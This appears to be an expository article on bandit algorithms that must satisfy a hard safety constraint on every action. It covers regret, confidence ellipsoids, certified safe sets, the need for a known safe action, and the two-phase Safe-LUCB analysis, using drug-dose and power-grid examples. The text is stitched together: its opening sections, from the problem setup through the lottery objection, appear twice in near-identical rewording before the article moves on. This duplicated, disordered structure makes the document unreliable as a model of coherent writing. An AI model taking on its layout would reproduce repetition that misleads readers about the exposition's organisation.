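# Bandit algorithms that must satisfy a hard constraint on every action

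## The problem and the tools it needs

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm (the learner) picks one action in each of T rounds and sees a noisy reward for that action only. It therefore has to spend some rounds on actions it knows little about, and may earn less in those rounds than it could have with other actions. Researchers use the model for clinical trials, recommendation systems, advertising and wireless networks. In several of these applications an action can also do harm, and someone sets a limit on that harm. The strictest version of the problem applies the limit to every action the learner takes, starting with the first, even though the learner does not initially know which actions satisfy it.

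Much of the theory concerns linear bandits. An action is a vector x of d numbers, for instance the doses of d drugs in a combination, and its expected reward is θᵀx, the sum of those numbers weighted by a vector θ that the learner does not know. Because all actions share one θ, a round spent on one action usually teaches something about others. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, measure the learner by its regret:

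Regret = Σₜ (θᵀx* − θᵀxₜ)

Here xₜ is the action in round t and x* is the best action available. The definition uses expected rewards, so it doesn't count random variation in the rewards received. A learner that settles on a poor action loses a constant amount per round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. At a minimum, regret divided by T should go to zero, and good linear bandit algorithms keep regret to roughly d√T.

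The safety limit adds a second unknown vector, μ. Each action x has an expected cost μᵀx, which the learner usually observes with noise alongside the reward, and the chosen action must satisfy μᵀxₜ ≤ τ in every round. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a drug that may relieve a symptom very well but have unacceptable side effects. Another of its examples is an app whose notifications keep customers engaged but can also tire them until they opt out, so the company wants to maximize engagement while keeping churn under a threshold.

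The rule must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, where δ is a small number the designer chooses. It limits only the expected cost, so a patient's bad reaction to a dose that is safe on average does not count as a violation. The benchmark x* in the regret is now the best action that is truly safe, so the regret excludes rewards that the learner could have obtained only by breaking the rule.

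### Four places to put the limit

Some constrained bandit problems limit the total over a run instead of each action, and the difference matters a good deal to the patient in any particular round. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gives the learner a budget for each resource over the whole run, and the process stops once total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. In one of the paper's examples, a shop has B items to offer to T customers at prices it can vary. A budget over the run suits stock because unsold items can be sold later.

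Conservative bandits instead require cumulative reward to stay above a minimum. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to experiment with its website but must never have lost more than 10% of the revenue its current site would have earned by that point. If the default action has expected reward r₀ and α is the fraction that may be lost, the sum of expected rewards after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)·t·r₀, for every t. Each round on the default action adds αr₀ to the learner's margin above this minimum. With α = 0.1, nine such rounds add 0.9r₀, exactly enough to offset one round that earns nothing.

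A hard constraint on every action requires that, with high probability over the whole run, no action's expected cost exceeds τ. In another formulation, the learner must keep the total violation, Σₜ max(μᵀxₜ − τ, 0), small. Safe rounds add zero to this sum, however far their expected costs are below τ.

A two-round example separates the four constraints. Let τ = 0.3, and suppose the learner plays an action with cost 0.4 and then one with cost 0.2. The total cost is 0.6, which exactly meets a budget of 0.3 per round over two rounds. Similarly, rewards of 0.4 and then 0.2 satisfy a reward floor of 0.3 per round, but the reverse order breaks it after the first round because the floor applies at every moment. If the limit τ applies to every action, the first action breaks it and the second can't repair that. The total violation is 0.1, because it counts only the excess over τ. *Constrained Linear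 Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) describes the knapsack learner as saving slack in one round and using it in another, which is possible only when the constraint adds up signed differences.

Even when a budget is checked every round, the learner can offset high-cost actions with low-cost ones. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) requires cumulative cost to always stay below an allowance that grows by a fixed amount each round. The learner therefore cannot overspend first and compensate later, but it can still save in early rounds and spend more than the per-round amount afterwards.

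Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give an example with two arms (actions). One has expected reward 1/2 and risk 0, and the other has expected reward 1 and risk 1. With τ = 0.3 and 1,000 patients, the best policy under a total risk budget of 300 gives the dangerous treatment to 300 patients and earns an expected reward of 650. A limit of τ on every action rules out that treatment and lowers the best achievable reward to 500. This loss of 150 comes from protecting each patient separately, so learning more about the arms cannot recover it. Chen and colleagues argue that a clinical trial should accept the loss, since alternating between a useless placebo and a harmful dose helps nobody.

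They do not require zero violation, though. They accept slightly worse nausea in a few patients to find a dose that works for everyone else. This reasoning supports a bound on total violation, but it fails when a single mistake is irreversible. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more carefully afterwards.

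Papers in this literature use "hard" and "soft" inconsistently, so a paper's formula for violation is a better guide to its guarantee than either word. Gangrade and Saligrama use "hard" enforcement for zero violation with high probability, and "soft" enforcement for a total violation that grows more slowly than T. Hikima (2023), in *Multi-point Feedback of Bandit Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, uses "cumulative hard constraint violation" for the sum of the positive parts. "Hard" here means that slack in one round does not cancel a violation in another. He guarantees only that this sum grows sublinearly, so individual rounds may still break the limit. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) uses "soft constraints" for essentially the same sum, and Chen and colleagues at one point apply "hard constraint" to the knapsack total.

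### From noisy costs to a set of safe actions

To respect a limit on μᵀx without knowing μ, the learner needs an estimate of μ and an honest statement of how wrong the estimate could be. The estimate comes from regularised least squares. After t − 1 rounds, with actions x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and observed costs C₁, …, Cₜ₋₁, the learner computes

Vₜ = λI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ and μ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ Cₛxₛ.

The matrix Vₜ records how much the learner has explored in each direction of the action space, and the small constant λ > 0 keeps it invertible before there are enough data. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It contains every vector v with

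√((v − μ̂ₜ)ᵀ Vₜ (v − μ̂ₜ)) ≤ βₜ.

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the learner has collected many informative readings and wide where it has few. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved how large the radius has to be. In the form that later papers on safety use, it is

βₜ = R·√(d·log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S,

where R bounds the scale of the noise, L the length of any action and S the length of μ. The first term covers the noise. The second covers the bias that λ introduces by pulling the estimate towards zero.

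With this radius, the ellipsoid contains the true μ in all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. A hard constraint needs this simultaneous guarantee because, if the guarantee held with probability 1 − δ only for each round separately, the chance of at least one failure could grow over a long run. The simultaneous guarantee is harder to prove than it looks because each action depends on earlier noise, so the data are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier papers contained errors from overlooking this dependence.

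For a single action x, the ellipsoid gives an interval for the expected cost, centered at the estimate μ̂ₜᵀx with half-width βₜ·√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). The learner can use these intervals to form two sets. The certified set contains the actions that are safe under every parameter in the confidence set, meaning the top of the interval is at most τ. The possible set contains the actions that are safe under at least one such parameter, meaning the bottom of the interval is at most τ. As long as the confidence set contains the true μ, every certified action is safe and every safe action is in the possible set.

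For example, a drug might have a dose x between 0 and 1. Its benefit equals the dose (θ = 1), its side effects have expected size μx with a true μ of 0.5, and the limit on that size is τ = 0.3. The learner does not know μ, only that it is at most 1. If μ were 1, a dose of 0.3 would exactly meet the limit, so the certified set starts as x ≤ 0.3. Under the true μ, doses up to 0.6 meet the limit. Since μ could still be 0.3 or less as far as the learner knows, every dose up to 1 might meet it.

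Suppose the learner now collects data until its estimate of μ is 0.5 ± 0.1. In the worst case, μ = 0.6, so only doses up to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 are certified safe. In the best case, μ = 0.4, and doses up to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 would be safe. A learner that gives only certified doses violates nothing, but it loses at least 0.1 of benefit per round compared with the best safe dose. Giving a dose of 0.75 instead would have an expected cost of 0.375 and add 0.075 to the total violation each round.

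The formula for βₜ also shows how long the learner needs to get that far. In one dimension the error bar is βₜ/√Vₜ, and n rounds at dose x give Vₜ = λ + nx². With noise of scale R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = S = 1, a learner that keeps the dose at 0.3 needs about 240 rounds to bring the error bar down to 0.1. At the best safe dose of 0.6 it would need only about 54, because a larger dose has a larger effect relative to the noise. A cautious dose therefore gives less benefit and also makes the learner slower to find out that a larger dose is safe.

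A further difficulty affects most regret proofs in this field. An ordinary bandit algorithm is optimistic: it picks the action with the highest reward under the most favourable parameter in its confidence set. The standard proof needs this optimistic value to be at least as high as the true value of the best action, which holds because the best action is among the candidates. A certified set may not contain the best safe action; in the example, the best safe dose is 0.6 and the certified set ends at 0.5. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, identify this as a key difference between their analysis and the classical one. A learner that chooses from the possible set avoids the problem, since that set always contains the best safe action, but it loses the guarantee of zero violations.

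### Why zero violation needs a head start

The initial certified set in the dose example came from assuming, before the learner had seen any data, that μ is at most 1. Without that assumption, μ could be arbitrarily large, and only x = 0 would be certified. A dose of zero has zero cost whatever μ is, so its reading is pure noise. The learner would learn nothing about μ and would stay at zero forever.

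Amani and colleagues use the d-dimensional version of the same assumption. If the action set contains the origin and μ has length at most S, then every action of length at most τ/S is safe before the first observation, and their learner begins by exploring at random inside a set of this kind. Pacchiano and colleagues instead assume a known safe action x₀ with expected cost c₀ strictly below τ. They call knowledge of such an action absolutely necessary, since the constraint applies from the very first round, when there are no data to appeal to. Their example is a company's current strategy, which is safe and performs reasonably well, so it makes sense to treat its cost and reward as known. (The learner can do without exact knowledge of c₀ and of the reward r₀, because it can estimate both by playing x₀ for a while.)

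The learner must know a specific safe action, not just that one exists. The Slater condition, a common assumption in constrained optimisation, requires only that some action satisfies every constraint with room to spare. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* also assumes that the learner knows such a strategy and its cost, so that it can explore in the early rounds without a violation. Gangrade and Saligrama assume only that a safe action exists, and they obtain a total violation that is sublinear but not zero.

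From x₀ the learner can move a little way towards any other action x. The mixture (1 − γ)x₀ + γx has expected cost (1 − γ)c₀ + γμᵀx. If no action costs more than 1, the mixture is certain to be safe whenever

γ ≤ (τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

In the dose example, x₀ = 0 and c₀ = 0, so γ can be 0.3, which recovers the initial certified set. If the known safe action had a cost of 0.29, the largest safe step would be about 0.014. A smaller safety margin τ − c₀ therefore means smaller first steps and larger regret bounds.

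The learner can take this step only if the mixture is also an action. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore require the action set to be star-convex around x₀, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from x₀ to each of its other points. Every convex set that contains x₀ qualifies. Some non-convex sets do too. Suppose doctors can give any one of three drugs, at any dose from zero up, but must never combine them. The action set is then three lines that meet at the zero dose. It is not convex, but the learner can still raise the dose of each drug gradually and monitor the side effects.

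Cut the spokes down to their endpoints and the method breaks. Suppose that each drug comes only as one pill of fixed strength, and that the drugs have nothing to do with each other. The ordinary multi-armed bandit has this structure. Formally it is a linear bandit in which every arm has a coordinate of its own, so the placebo can run for a million rounds without narrowing the confidence set in the direction of any pill. The only way to learn what a pill costs is to give it to someone, and that might be the violation. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem with a high-probability limit on every action when the arms are unrelated. (There is a trivial exception, where what the learner knows in advance already shows a pill to be safe.)

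One response is to apply the constraint to a lottery over arms. Pacchiano and colleagues also study this version, in which the learner picks the placebo with high probability and an untested pill with low probability, so that the expected cost of the draw stays under τ. The algebra is the same as for the mixture above, with γ now a probability, but each patient receives either the placebo or the pill. Chen and colleagues object that in their two-arm example the best lottery picks the dangerous arm with probability τ in every round, which exposes about as many people to it as the knapsack policy does. I think the objection is right for anyone who wants a hard constraint on every action, because a lottery that satisfies the constraint in expectation can still select an unsafe treatment.

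## The problem and the tools it needs

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm (the learner) picks one action in each of T rounds and receives a noisy reward for that action alone. It therefore has to spend some rounds on actions it knows little about, which may earn less than other actions would have. Researchers use the model for clinical trials, recommendation systems, advertising and wireless networks. In several of these applications an action can also do harm, and someone sets a limit on how much harm is acceptable. The strictest version of the problem applies that limit to every action the learner takes, starting with the first, even though the learner does not know at the start which actions satisfy it.

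Much of the theory concerns linear bandits. An action is a vector x of d numbers, for instance the doses of d drugs in a combination, and its expected reward is θᵀx, the sum of those numbers weighted by a vector θ that the learner does not know. Because all actions share one θ, a round spent on one action usually teaches something about others. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, measure the learner by its regret:

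Regret = Σₜ (θᵀx* − θᵀxₜ)

Here xₜ is the action in round t and x* is the best action available. The definition uses expected rewards, so random noise in the rewards doesn't count toward regret. A learner that settles on a poor action loses a constant amount per round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. At a minimum, regret divided by T should go to zero as T grows. Good algorithms for linear bandits keep regret to roughly d√T.

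The safety limit adds a second unknown vector, μ. Each action x has an expected cost μᵀx, and the learner must keep μᵀxₜ ≤ τ in every round t. The learner usually observes a noisy measurement of the cost alongside the reward. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a drug that may relieve a symptom very well but have unacceptable side effects. Another example is an app whose notifications keep customers engaged but can also tire them until they opt out, so the company wants to maximize engagement while keeping churn under a threshold.

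The rule must hold over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses. It limits only the expected cost, so a patient's bad reaction to a dose that is safe on average does not count as a violation. The benchmark x* in the regret is now the best action that is truly safe, so the regret does not include rewards that the learner could have earned only by breaking the rule.

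### Four places to put the limit

Other constrained bandit problems don't limit each action separately, and the difference matters a good deal to the patient in any particular round. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gives the learner a budget for its total consumption of each resource over the run, and the process stops once any budget is exceeded. One of its examples is a shop with B items to offer to T customers at prices it can vary. A budget over the run suits stock because the shop can sell leftover items later.

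Conservative bandits instead set a minimum on cumulative reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to experiment with its website but must never have lost more than 10% of the revenue its current site would have earned. If the default action has expected reward r₀ and α is the fraction the learner may lose, the sum of expected rewards after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)·t·r₀, for every t. Each round on the default adds αr₀ to the learner's reserve above this minimum. With α = 0.1, nine such rounds add 0.9r₀, exactly enough to offset one round that earns nothing.

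Under a hard constraint on every action, the learner has no such reserve. With high probability over the whole run, no action's expected cost may exceed τ. The remaining formulation measures the total violation, Σₜ max(μᵀxₜ − τ, 0), and requires the learner to keep it small. A safe round adds zero to this sum, however far its expected cost is below τ.

Two rounds are enough to separate the four kinds of constraint. Let τ = 0.3, and suppose the learner plays one action with cost 0.4 and one with cost 0.2. The total cost is 0.6, which exactly meets a budget of 0.3 per round over two rounds. A reward floor of 0.3 per round works in the same way, but the order matters because the floor applies at every moment. Rewards of 0.4 and then 0.2 satisfy it, while 0.2 and then 0.4 break it after one round. Under a limit on every action, the action with cost 0.4 is a failure, and the lower cost of the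 other action does not make up for it. The total violation is 0.1, again with no credit for the round below the limit. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe the knapsack learner as saving slack in one round and using it in another, which is possible only where the constraint adds up signed differences.

Checking a budget more often still lets the learner offset overspending in some rounds with underspending in others. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) requires that, after every round, cumulative cost be no more than a fixed per-round allowance multiplied by the number of rounds so far. This prevents the learner from overspending first and compensating later, but it can still underspend in early rounds and exceed the per-round allowance afterwards.

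*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses an example with two arms (actions) to show how much harm a total budget can allow. One arm has expected reward 1/2 and cost 0, and the other has reward 1 and cost 1. With τ = 0.3 and 1,000 patients, the best policy under a total budget gives the second treatment to 300 patients and earns 650. A limit on every action rules that treatment out, so the best achievable reward is 500. Protecting each patient separately therefore lowers the reward by 150, and learning cannot recover the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that a clinical trial should accept this loss, because alternating between a useless placebo and a harmful dose helps nobody.

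They still allow some violation, though, because they consider slightly worse nausea in a few patients acceptable if it helps find a dose that works for everyone else. This is the reasoning behind a bound on total violation, and it fails when a single mistake is irreversible. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

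Papers in this literature use "hard" and "soft" differently, so readers need the formula to know what each one guarantees. Gangrade and Saligrama use "hard" enforcement for zero violation with high probability, and "soft" enforcement for a total violation that grows more slowly than T. Hikima (2023), in *Multi-point Feedback of Bandit Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, uses "cumulative hard constraint violation" for the sum of the positive parts, and guarantees only that this sum grows more slowly than T. Individual rounds may therefore break the limit, and "hard" means only that rounds within the limit cannot offset those violations. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) places essentially the same sum under "soft constraints", and Chen and colleagues at one point apply "hard constraint" to the knapsack total.

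### From noisy costs to a set of safe actions

To respect a limit on μᵀx without knowing μ, the learner needs an estimate of μ and a bound on how wrong the estimate could be. The estimate comes from regularised least squares. After t − 1 rounds, with actions x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and observed costs C₁, …, Cₜ₋₁, the learner computes

Vₜ = λI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ and μ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ Cₛxₛ.

The matrix Vₜ records how much the learner has explored in each direction of the action space, and the small constant λ > 0 keeps it invertible before there are enough data. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It contains every vector v with

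√((v − μ̂ₜ)ᵀ Vₜ (v − μ̂ₜ)) ≤ βₜ.

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the learner has collected many informative readings and wide where it has few. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved how large a radius suffices. In the form that later papers on safety use, it is

βₜ = R·√(d·log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S,

where R bounds the scale of the noise, L the length of any action and S the length of μ. The first term covers the noise. The second covers the bias that λ introduces by pulling the estimate towards zero.

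With this radius, the ellipsoid contains the true μ in all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. A hard constraint needs a guarantee that covers all rounds together, because if it held with probability 1 − δ for each round separately, the chance of at least one failure could grow over a long run. Such a guarantee is harder to prove because the learner picks each action based on earlier noise, so the data are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier papers made mistakes by overlooking this dependence.

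For a single action x, the confidence ellipsoid gives an interval for the expected cost, μ̂ₜᵀx ± βₜ·√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). The learner can use these intervals to form two sets. The certified set contains the actions that are safe under every parameter in the ellipsoid, meaning that the top of the interval is at most τ. The possible set contains the actions that are safe under at least one parameter in the ellipsoid, meaning that the bottom of the interval is at most τ. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true μ, every certified action is safe and every safe action is in the possible set.

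For example, a drug can be given at any dose x between 0 and 1. Its benefit equals the dose (θ = 1), its side effects have expected size μx with a true μ of 0.5, and the limit on them is τ = 0.3. The learner does not know μ, but knows that it is at most 1. If μ were 1, a dose of 0.3 would exactly meet the limit, so the certified set at the start is x ≤ 0.3, although doses up to 0.6 are actually safe. Every dose up to 1 is still possibly safe, because μ could be 0.3 or less.

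Now suppose the learner has collected enough data to estimate μ as 0.5 ± 0.1. In the worst case μ is 0.6, so only doses up to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 are certified safe. In the best case μ is 0.4, so doses up to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 might be safe. A learner that stays inside the certified set never violates the constraint, but it gives at most 0.5 and loses at least 0.1 of benefit per round compared with the best safe dose. If it gave 0.75 instead, the expected cost would be 0.375, and each such round would add 0.075 to the total violation.

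The formula for βₜ also shows how long the learner needs to get that far. In one dimension the error bar is βₜ/√Vₜ, and n rounds at dose x give Vₜ = λ + nx². With noise of scale R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = S = 1, a learner at a constant dose of 0.3 needs about 240 rounds to bring the error bar down to 0.1. At the best safe dose of 0.6 it would need only about 54, because a larger dose has a larger effect relative to the same noise. Caution therefore reduces the benefit now and also delays the discovery that a higher dose would have been safe.

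Certified sets also complicate the regret proofs. An ordinary optimistic bandit algorithm picks the action with the highest reward under the most favourable parameter in its confidence set. The standard proof relies on this optimistic value being at least as high as the true value of the best action, which holds because the best action is among the candidates. A certified set may exclude the best safe action. In the example, the best safe dose is 0.6 and the certified set ends at 0.5. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, identify this as a key difference between their analysis and the classical one. A learner that chooses from the possible set avoids the problem, since that set contains the best safe action whenever the confidence set is correct, but it loses the guarantee of zero violations.

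### Why zero violation needs a head start

The initial certified set in the dose example came from assuming, before the learner had seen any data, that μ is at most 1. Without that assumption, μ could be 10 or 1,000, and the learner could certify only x = 0. A dose of zero has zero cost whatever μ is, so the reading is pure noise and gives no information about μ. The learner could therefore never certify a positive dose and would have to keep choosing zero.

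Amani and colleagues use the d-dimensional version of the same assumption. In the simplest case, if the action set contains the origin and μ has length at most S, every action of length at most τ/S is safe before the first observation, and their learner begins by exploring at random inside a set of this kind. Pacchiano and colleagues instead assume a known safe action x₀ with expected cost c₀ strictly below τ. They call knowledge of such an action absolutely necessary, since the constraint applies from the very first round, when there are no data to appeal to. Their example is a company's current strategy, which is safe and performs reasonably well. (The learner can do without exact knowledge of c₀ and of the reward r₀, because it can estimate both by playing x₀ for a while.)

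The learner has to know a safe action, not just that one exists. The Slater condition, a common assumption in constrained optimisation, guarantees only that some action satisfies every constraint with a margin. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* also assumes that the learner knows such a strategy and its constraint values, so that it can explore in the early rounds without a violation. Gangrade and Saligrama assume only that a safe action exists, and obtain a total violation that is sublinear but not zero.

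From x₀ the learner can move a little way towards any other action x. The mixture (1 − γ)x₀ + γx has expected cost (1 − γ)c₀ + γμᵀx. If no action costs more than 1, the mixture is certain to be safe whenever

γ ≤ (τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

In the dose example, x₀ = 0 and c₀ = 0, so γ can be 0.3, which recovers the initial certified set. If the known safe action had a cost of 0.29, the largest step with this guarantee would be about 0.014. The safety margin τ − c₀ determines how far the learner can initially move from the known safe action, and the regret bounds grow as this margin shrinks.

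The step is available only if the mixture is also an action. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore require the action set to be star-convex around x₀, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from x₀ to each of its other points. Every convex set that contains x₀ meets this requirement, and so do some non-convex sets. For example, doctors may be allowed to give any one of three drugs, at any dose from zero to some maximum, but never to combine them. The action set then consists of three line segments that meet at the zero dose, x₀. The learner can still raise the dose of each drug gradually and watch for side effects.

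Suppose instead that each drug comes only as one pill of fixed strength, and that the drugs have nothing to do with each other. The ordinary multi-armed bandit has this structure. Formally it is a linear bandit in which every arm has a coordinate of its own, so the placebo can run for a million rounds without telling the learner anything about any pill. The only way to learn what a pill costs is to give it to someone, and that might be the violation. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that the problem with a high-probability limit on every action has no solution when the arms are unrelated. (There is a trivial exception, where what the learner knows in advance already shows a pill to be safe.)

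One response is to apply the constraint to a lottery over arms. Pacchiano and colleagues also study this version, in which the learner can pick the placebo with high probability and an untested pill with low probability, so that the expected cost of the draw stays under τ. The algebra is the same as for the mixture above, with γ now a probability, but the patient may receive an unsafe treatment even when the lottery is safe. Chen and colleagues object that in their two-arm example the best lottery picks the dangerous arm with probability τ in every round, which exposes about as many people to it as the knapsack policy does. Anyone who wants a hard constraint on every action has to accept this objection.

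Some assumption is unavoidable. Liaw and Plaut recall the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions is unboundedly good, the other is unboundedly bad, and the learner can only guess which is which. They find that most zero-violation results that rely on a safe fallback action assume that the violation in any one step is bounded and that the fallback satisfies the constraints with a known amount of slack. Together, these assumptions let the learner explore aggressively with some known probability. Both appear in the formula for γ, where the 1 in the denominator is the bound on harm and τ − c₀ in the numerator is the slack. If the worst action in the dose example could cause a harm of 100 instead of 1, the largest step guaranteed to be safe would fall from 0.3 to 0.003, and with no bound on harm, no step of any size would be guaranteed safe.

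Liaw and Plaut consider bounded harm the wrong assumption when a single action can be catastrophic. In their model, the learner sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Instead of bounding harm globally, they assume that the policy's reward changes at a limited rate as inputs move away from a familiar one where committing is known to be good. This makes cautious learning possible near the familiar input. But when every input lies far from it, at a distance that grows with T, no algorithm can guarantee expected regret that grows more slowly than T.

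## Exploring first inside a set known to be safe

When the harm of a single action has a known bound, a learner can begin in a small region where every action is certain to be safe, and collect data there until it can certify better actions as safe. Safe-LUCB, proposed by Amani and colleagues in 2019, does this in two phases. It explores at random for T′ rounds, then plays whichever certified action looks best for the remaining T − T′ rounds. A longer first phase lets the learner certify better actions, but it loses reward in each extra round of exploration. The right length depends on how close the best safe action is to the limit.

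### One unknown vector for reward and cost

In this model a single unknown vector θ determines both reward and cost. Action x has expected reward θᵀx and expected cost θᵀBx, where B is a known matrix, so the cost vector is μ = Bᵀθ. (Amani and colleagues minimise a loss instead. Reversing the signs of the loss and of B gives the form used here.) After each action the learner observes a noisy reward but never the cost. It can still learn about costs because B is known, so an estimate of θ also gives an estimate of Bᵀθ.

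The motivating example is an electricity system whose operator influences customers' demand to reduce costs, but must keep the grid within its operating limits at every moment. In this example, B could represent the known physics of the grid and θ the unknown behaviour of the customers.

The action set is convex and contains the origin in its interior, and τ is positive. Doing nothing (x = 0) therefore costs nothing and serves as the known safe action, with a safety margin of τ. The learner also knows that θ has length at most S, so action x can cost at most S‖Bx‖. With B included, the initial safe set of the previous section therefore consists of the actions with

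‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S.

In phase one, Safe-LUCB draws its actions independently and uniformly from this set.

The draws are random so that they cover every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Vₜ, written λmin(Vₜ), measures exploration in the direction the learner knows least about. For any action x, the half-width of the confidence interval satisfies

βₜ·√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x) ≤ βₜ‖x‖/√λmin(Vₜ).

Raising the smallest eigenvalue narrows the intervals for all actions, including actions far outside the starting set that the learner has never been allowed to try.

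Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the random draws, which is the rate at which phase one adds information in the worst direction. Amani and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

λmin(V) ≥ λ + λ₋T′/2 at the end of phase one,

as long as T′ is at least (8L²/λ₋)·log(d/δ). In other words, the learner gets at least half of the information it would expect on average. The proof relies on the draws being independent. Actions in phase two depend on earlier noise, so the same argument does not cover them, and the analysis uses only the data from phase one to bound the smallest eigenvalue.

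A tight limit makes phase one slow. Suppose the whole edge of the starting set lies inside the action set, and the learner draws actions from that edge so that Bx points in every direction equally often. The rate of learning is then λ₋ = τ²/(dS²‖B‖²), where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. Halving τ halves the size of the permitted actions and cuts the rate to a quarter.

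In phase two the learner is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It computes the least-squares estimate θ̂ₜ and chooses the action x that maximises

θ̂ₜᵀx + βₜ·√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x), subject to θ̂ₜᵀBx + βₜ·√((Bx)ᵀVₜ⁻¹Bx) ≤ τ.

The constraint defines the certified set. The maximisation is not convex and can be hard to solve exactly, so for their simulations Amani and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with a slightly larger shape that has 2d corners. The learner solves one convex problem per corner and takes the best answer. This replacement increases the regret bound by a factor of √d.

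### The regret of safety

Let θ̃ₜ be the parameter in the confidence set under which the chosen action xₜ looks best. The expected reward lost in one round of phase two splits into two parts:

θᵀx* − θᵀxₜ = (θ̃ₜᵀxₜ − θᵀxₜ) + (θᵀx* − θ̃ₜᵀxₜ).

The first bracket is estimation error, the difference between the learner's optimistic estimate of xₜ's reward and its mean reward. It is at most 2βₜ·√(xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ), and the standard argument for linear bandits bounds its sum. Playing an action with a wide interval adds a lot to Vₜ in that action's direction, which narrows the intervals of similar actions. Over T rounds, the squared widths add up to about d·log T and the estimation errors to about d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

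Amani and colleagues call the second bracket the regret of safety. It arises because, as the previous section noted, even the learner's optimistic estimate can fall short of what x* would earn while x* is not yet certified as safe.

To bound this shortfall, consider scaling the best action down. The action set is convex and contains the origin, so αx* is an available action for any α between 0 and 1. Write w for √((Bx*)ᵀVₜ⁻¹Bx*), the width of the best action's cost interval before multiplying by βₜ. The scaled action is certain to be in the certified set if

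α·(θᵀBx* + 2βₜw) ≤ τ.

The factor of 2 appears because the true θ may be as far as βₜ from the estimate on one side, and some other parameter in the confidence set as far as βₜ on the other. Since the learner could have played αx*, its optimistic value is at least αθᵀx*. Rewards are at most 1, so the regret of safety is at most 1 − α. Taking the largest permitted α, and using the fact that x* costs at most τ, gives

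regret of safety in one round ≤ 2βₜw/τ ≤ 2βₜ‖B‖L/(τ·√λmin(Vₜ)).

So the loss from not yet having certified the best action as safe shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, which phase one controls.

### How long phase one has to last

The safety margin of the best safe action is Δ = τ − θᵀBx*, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. If Δ is positive, the learner does not need to know the cost of x* exactly. It can certify x* once 2βₜw is at most Δ. Substituting the bound on the smallest eigenvalue and solving for T′ gives, apart from a small correction for λ and the minimum length above,

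T′ ≥ 8L²‖B‖²β_T²/(λ₋Δ²).

The required length of phase one, T′, grows like log T because β_T² does. After phase one, x* is in the certified set, the regret of safety is never positive, and the algorithm behaves like an ordinary optimistic learner. Phase one adds at most 2T′ to the regret because rewards lie between −1 and 1. Total regret is of order √T·log T. Even without a safety constraint, no linear bandit algorithm can improve on √T growth.

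The dependence on 1/Δ² can make a logarithmic phase very long. In the dose example of the previous section, suppose the manufacturer sells no dose above 0.5. The best dose is then 0.5, and its expected cost is 0.25, so Δ = 0.05. With the same noise and confidence level as before, a learner that stays at a dose of 0.3 needs about 1,000 rounds to be sure of certifying it. If the maximum dose is 0.55, Δ falls to 0.025 and the learner needs about 5,400 rounds. If the maximum is 0.59, Δ is 0.005 and it needs about 183,000. If the maximum is 0.6 or more, no number of rounds is enough, because the best dose has an expected cost of exactly τ, and with any remaining uncertainty the learner can't rule out a slightly higher value.

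In that last case, Δ = 0, the learner can only make the regret of safety small. A longer phase one reduces it in every later round but costs up to 2 per round itself. After T′ rounds of exploration, the regret of safety over the rest of the run is at most KT/√T′, where K = 2√2·‖B‖Lβ_T/(τ√λ₋) collects everything that does not depend on T′ and depends on T only through a logarithm. The learner therefore wants to minimise

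2T′ + KT/√T′.

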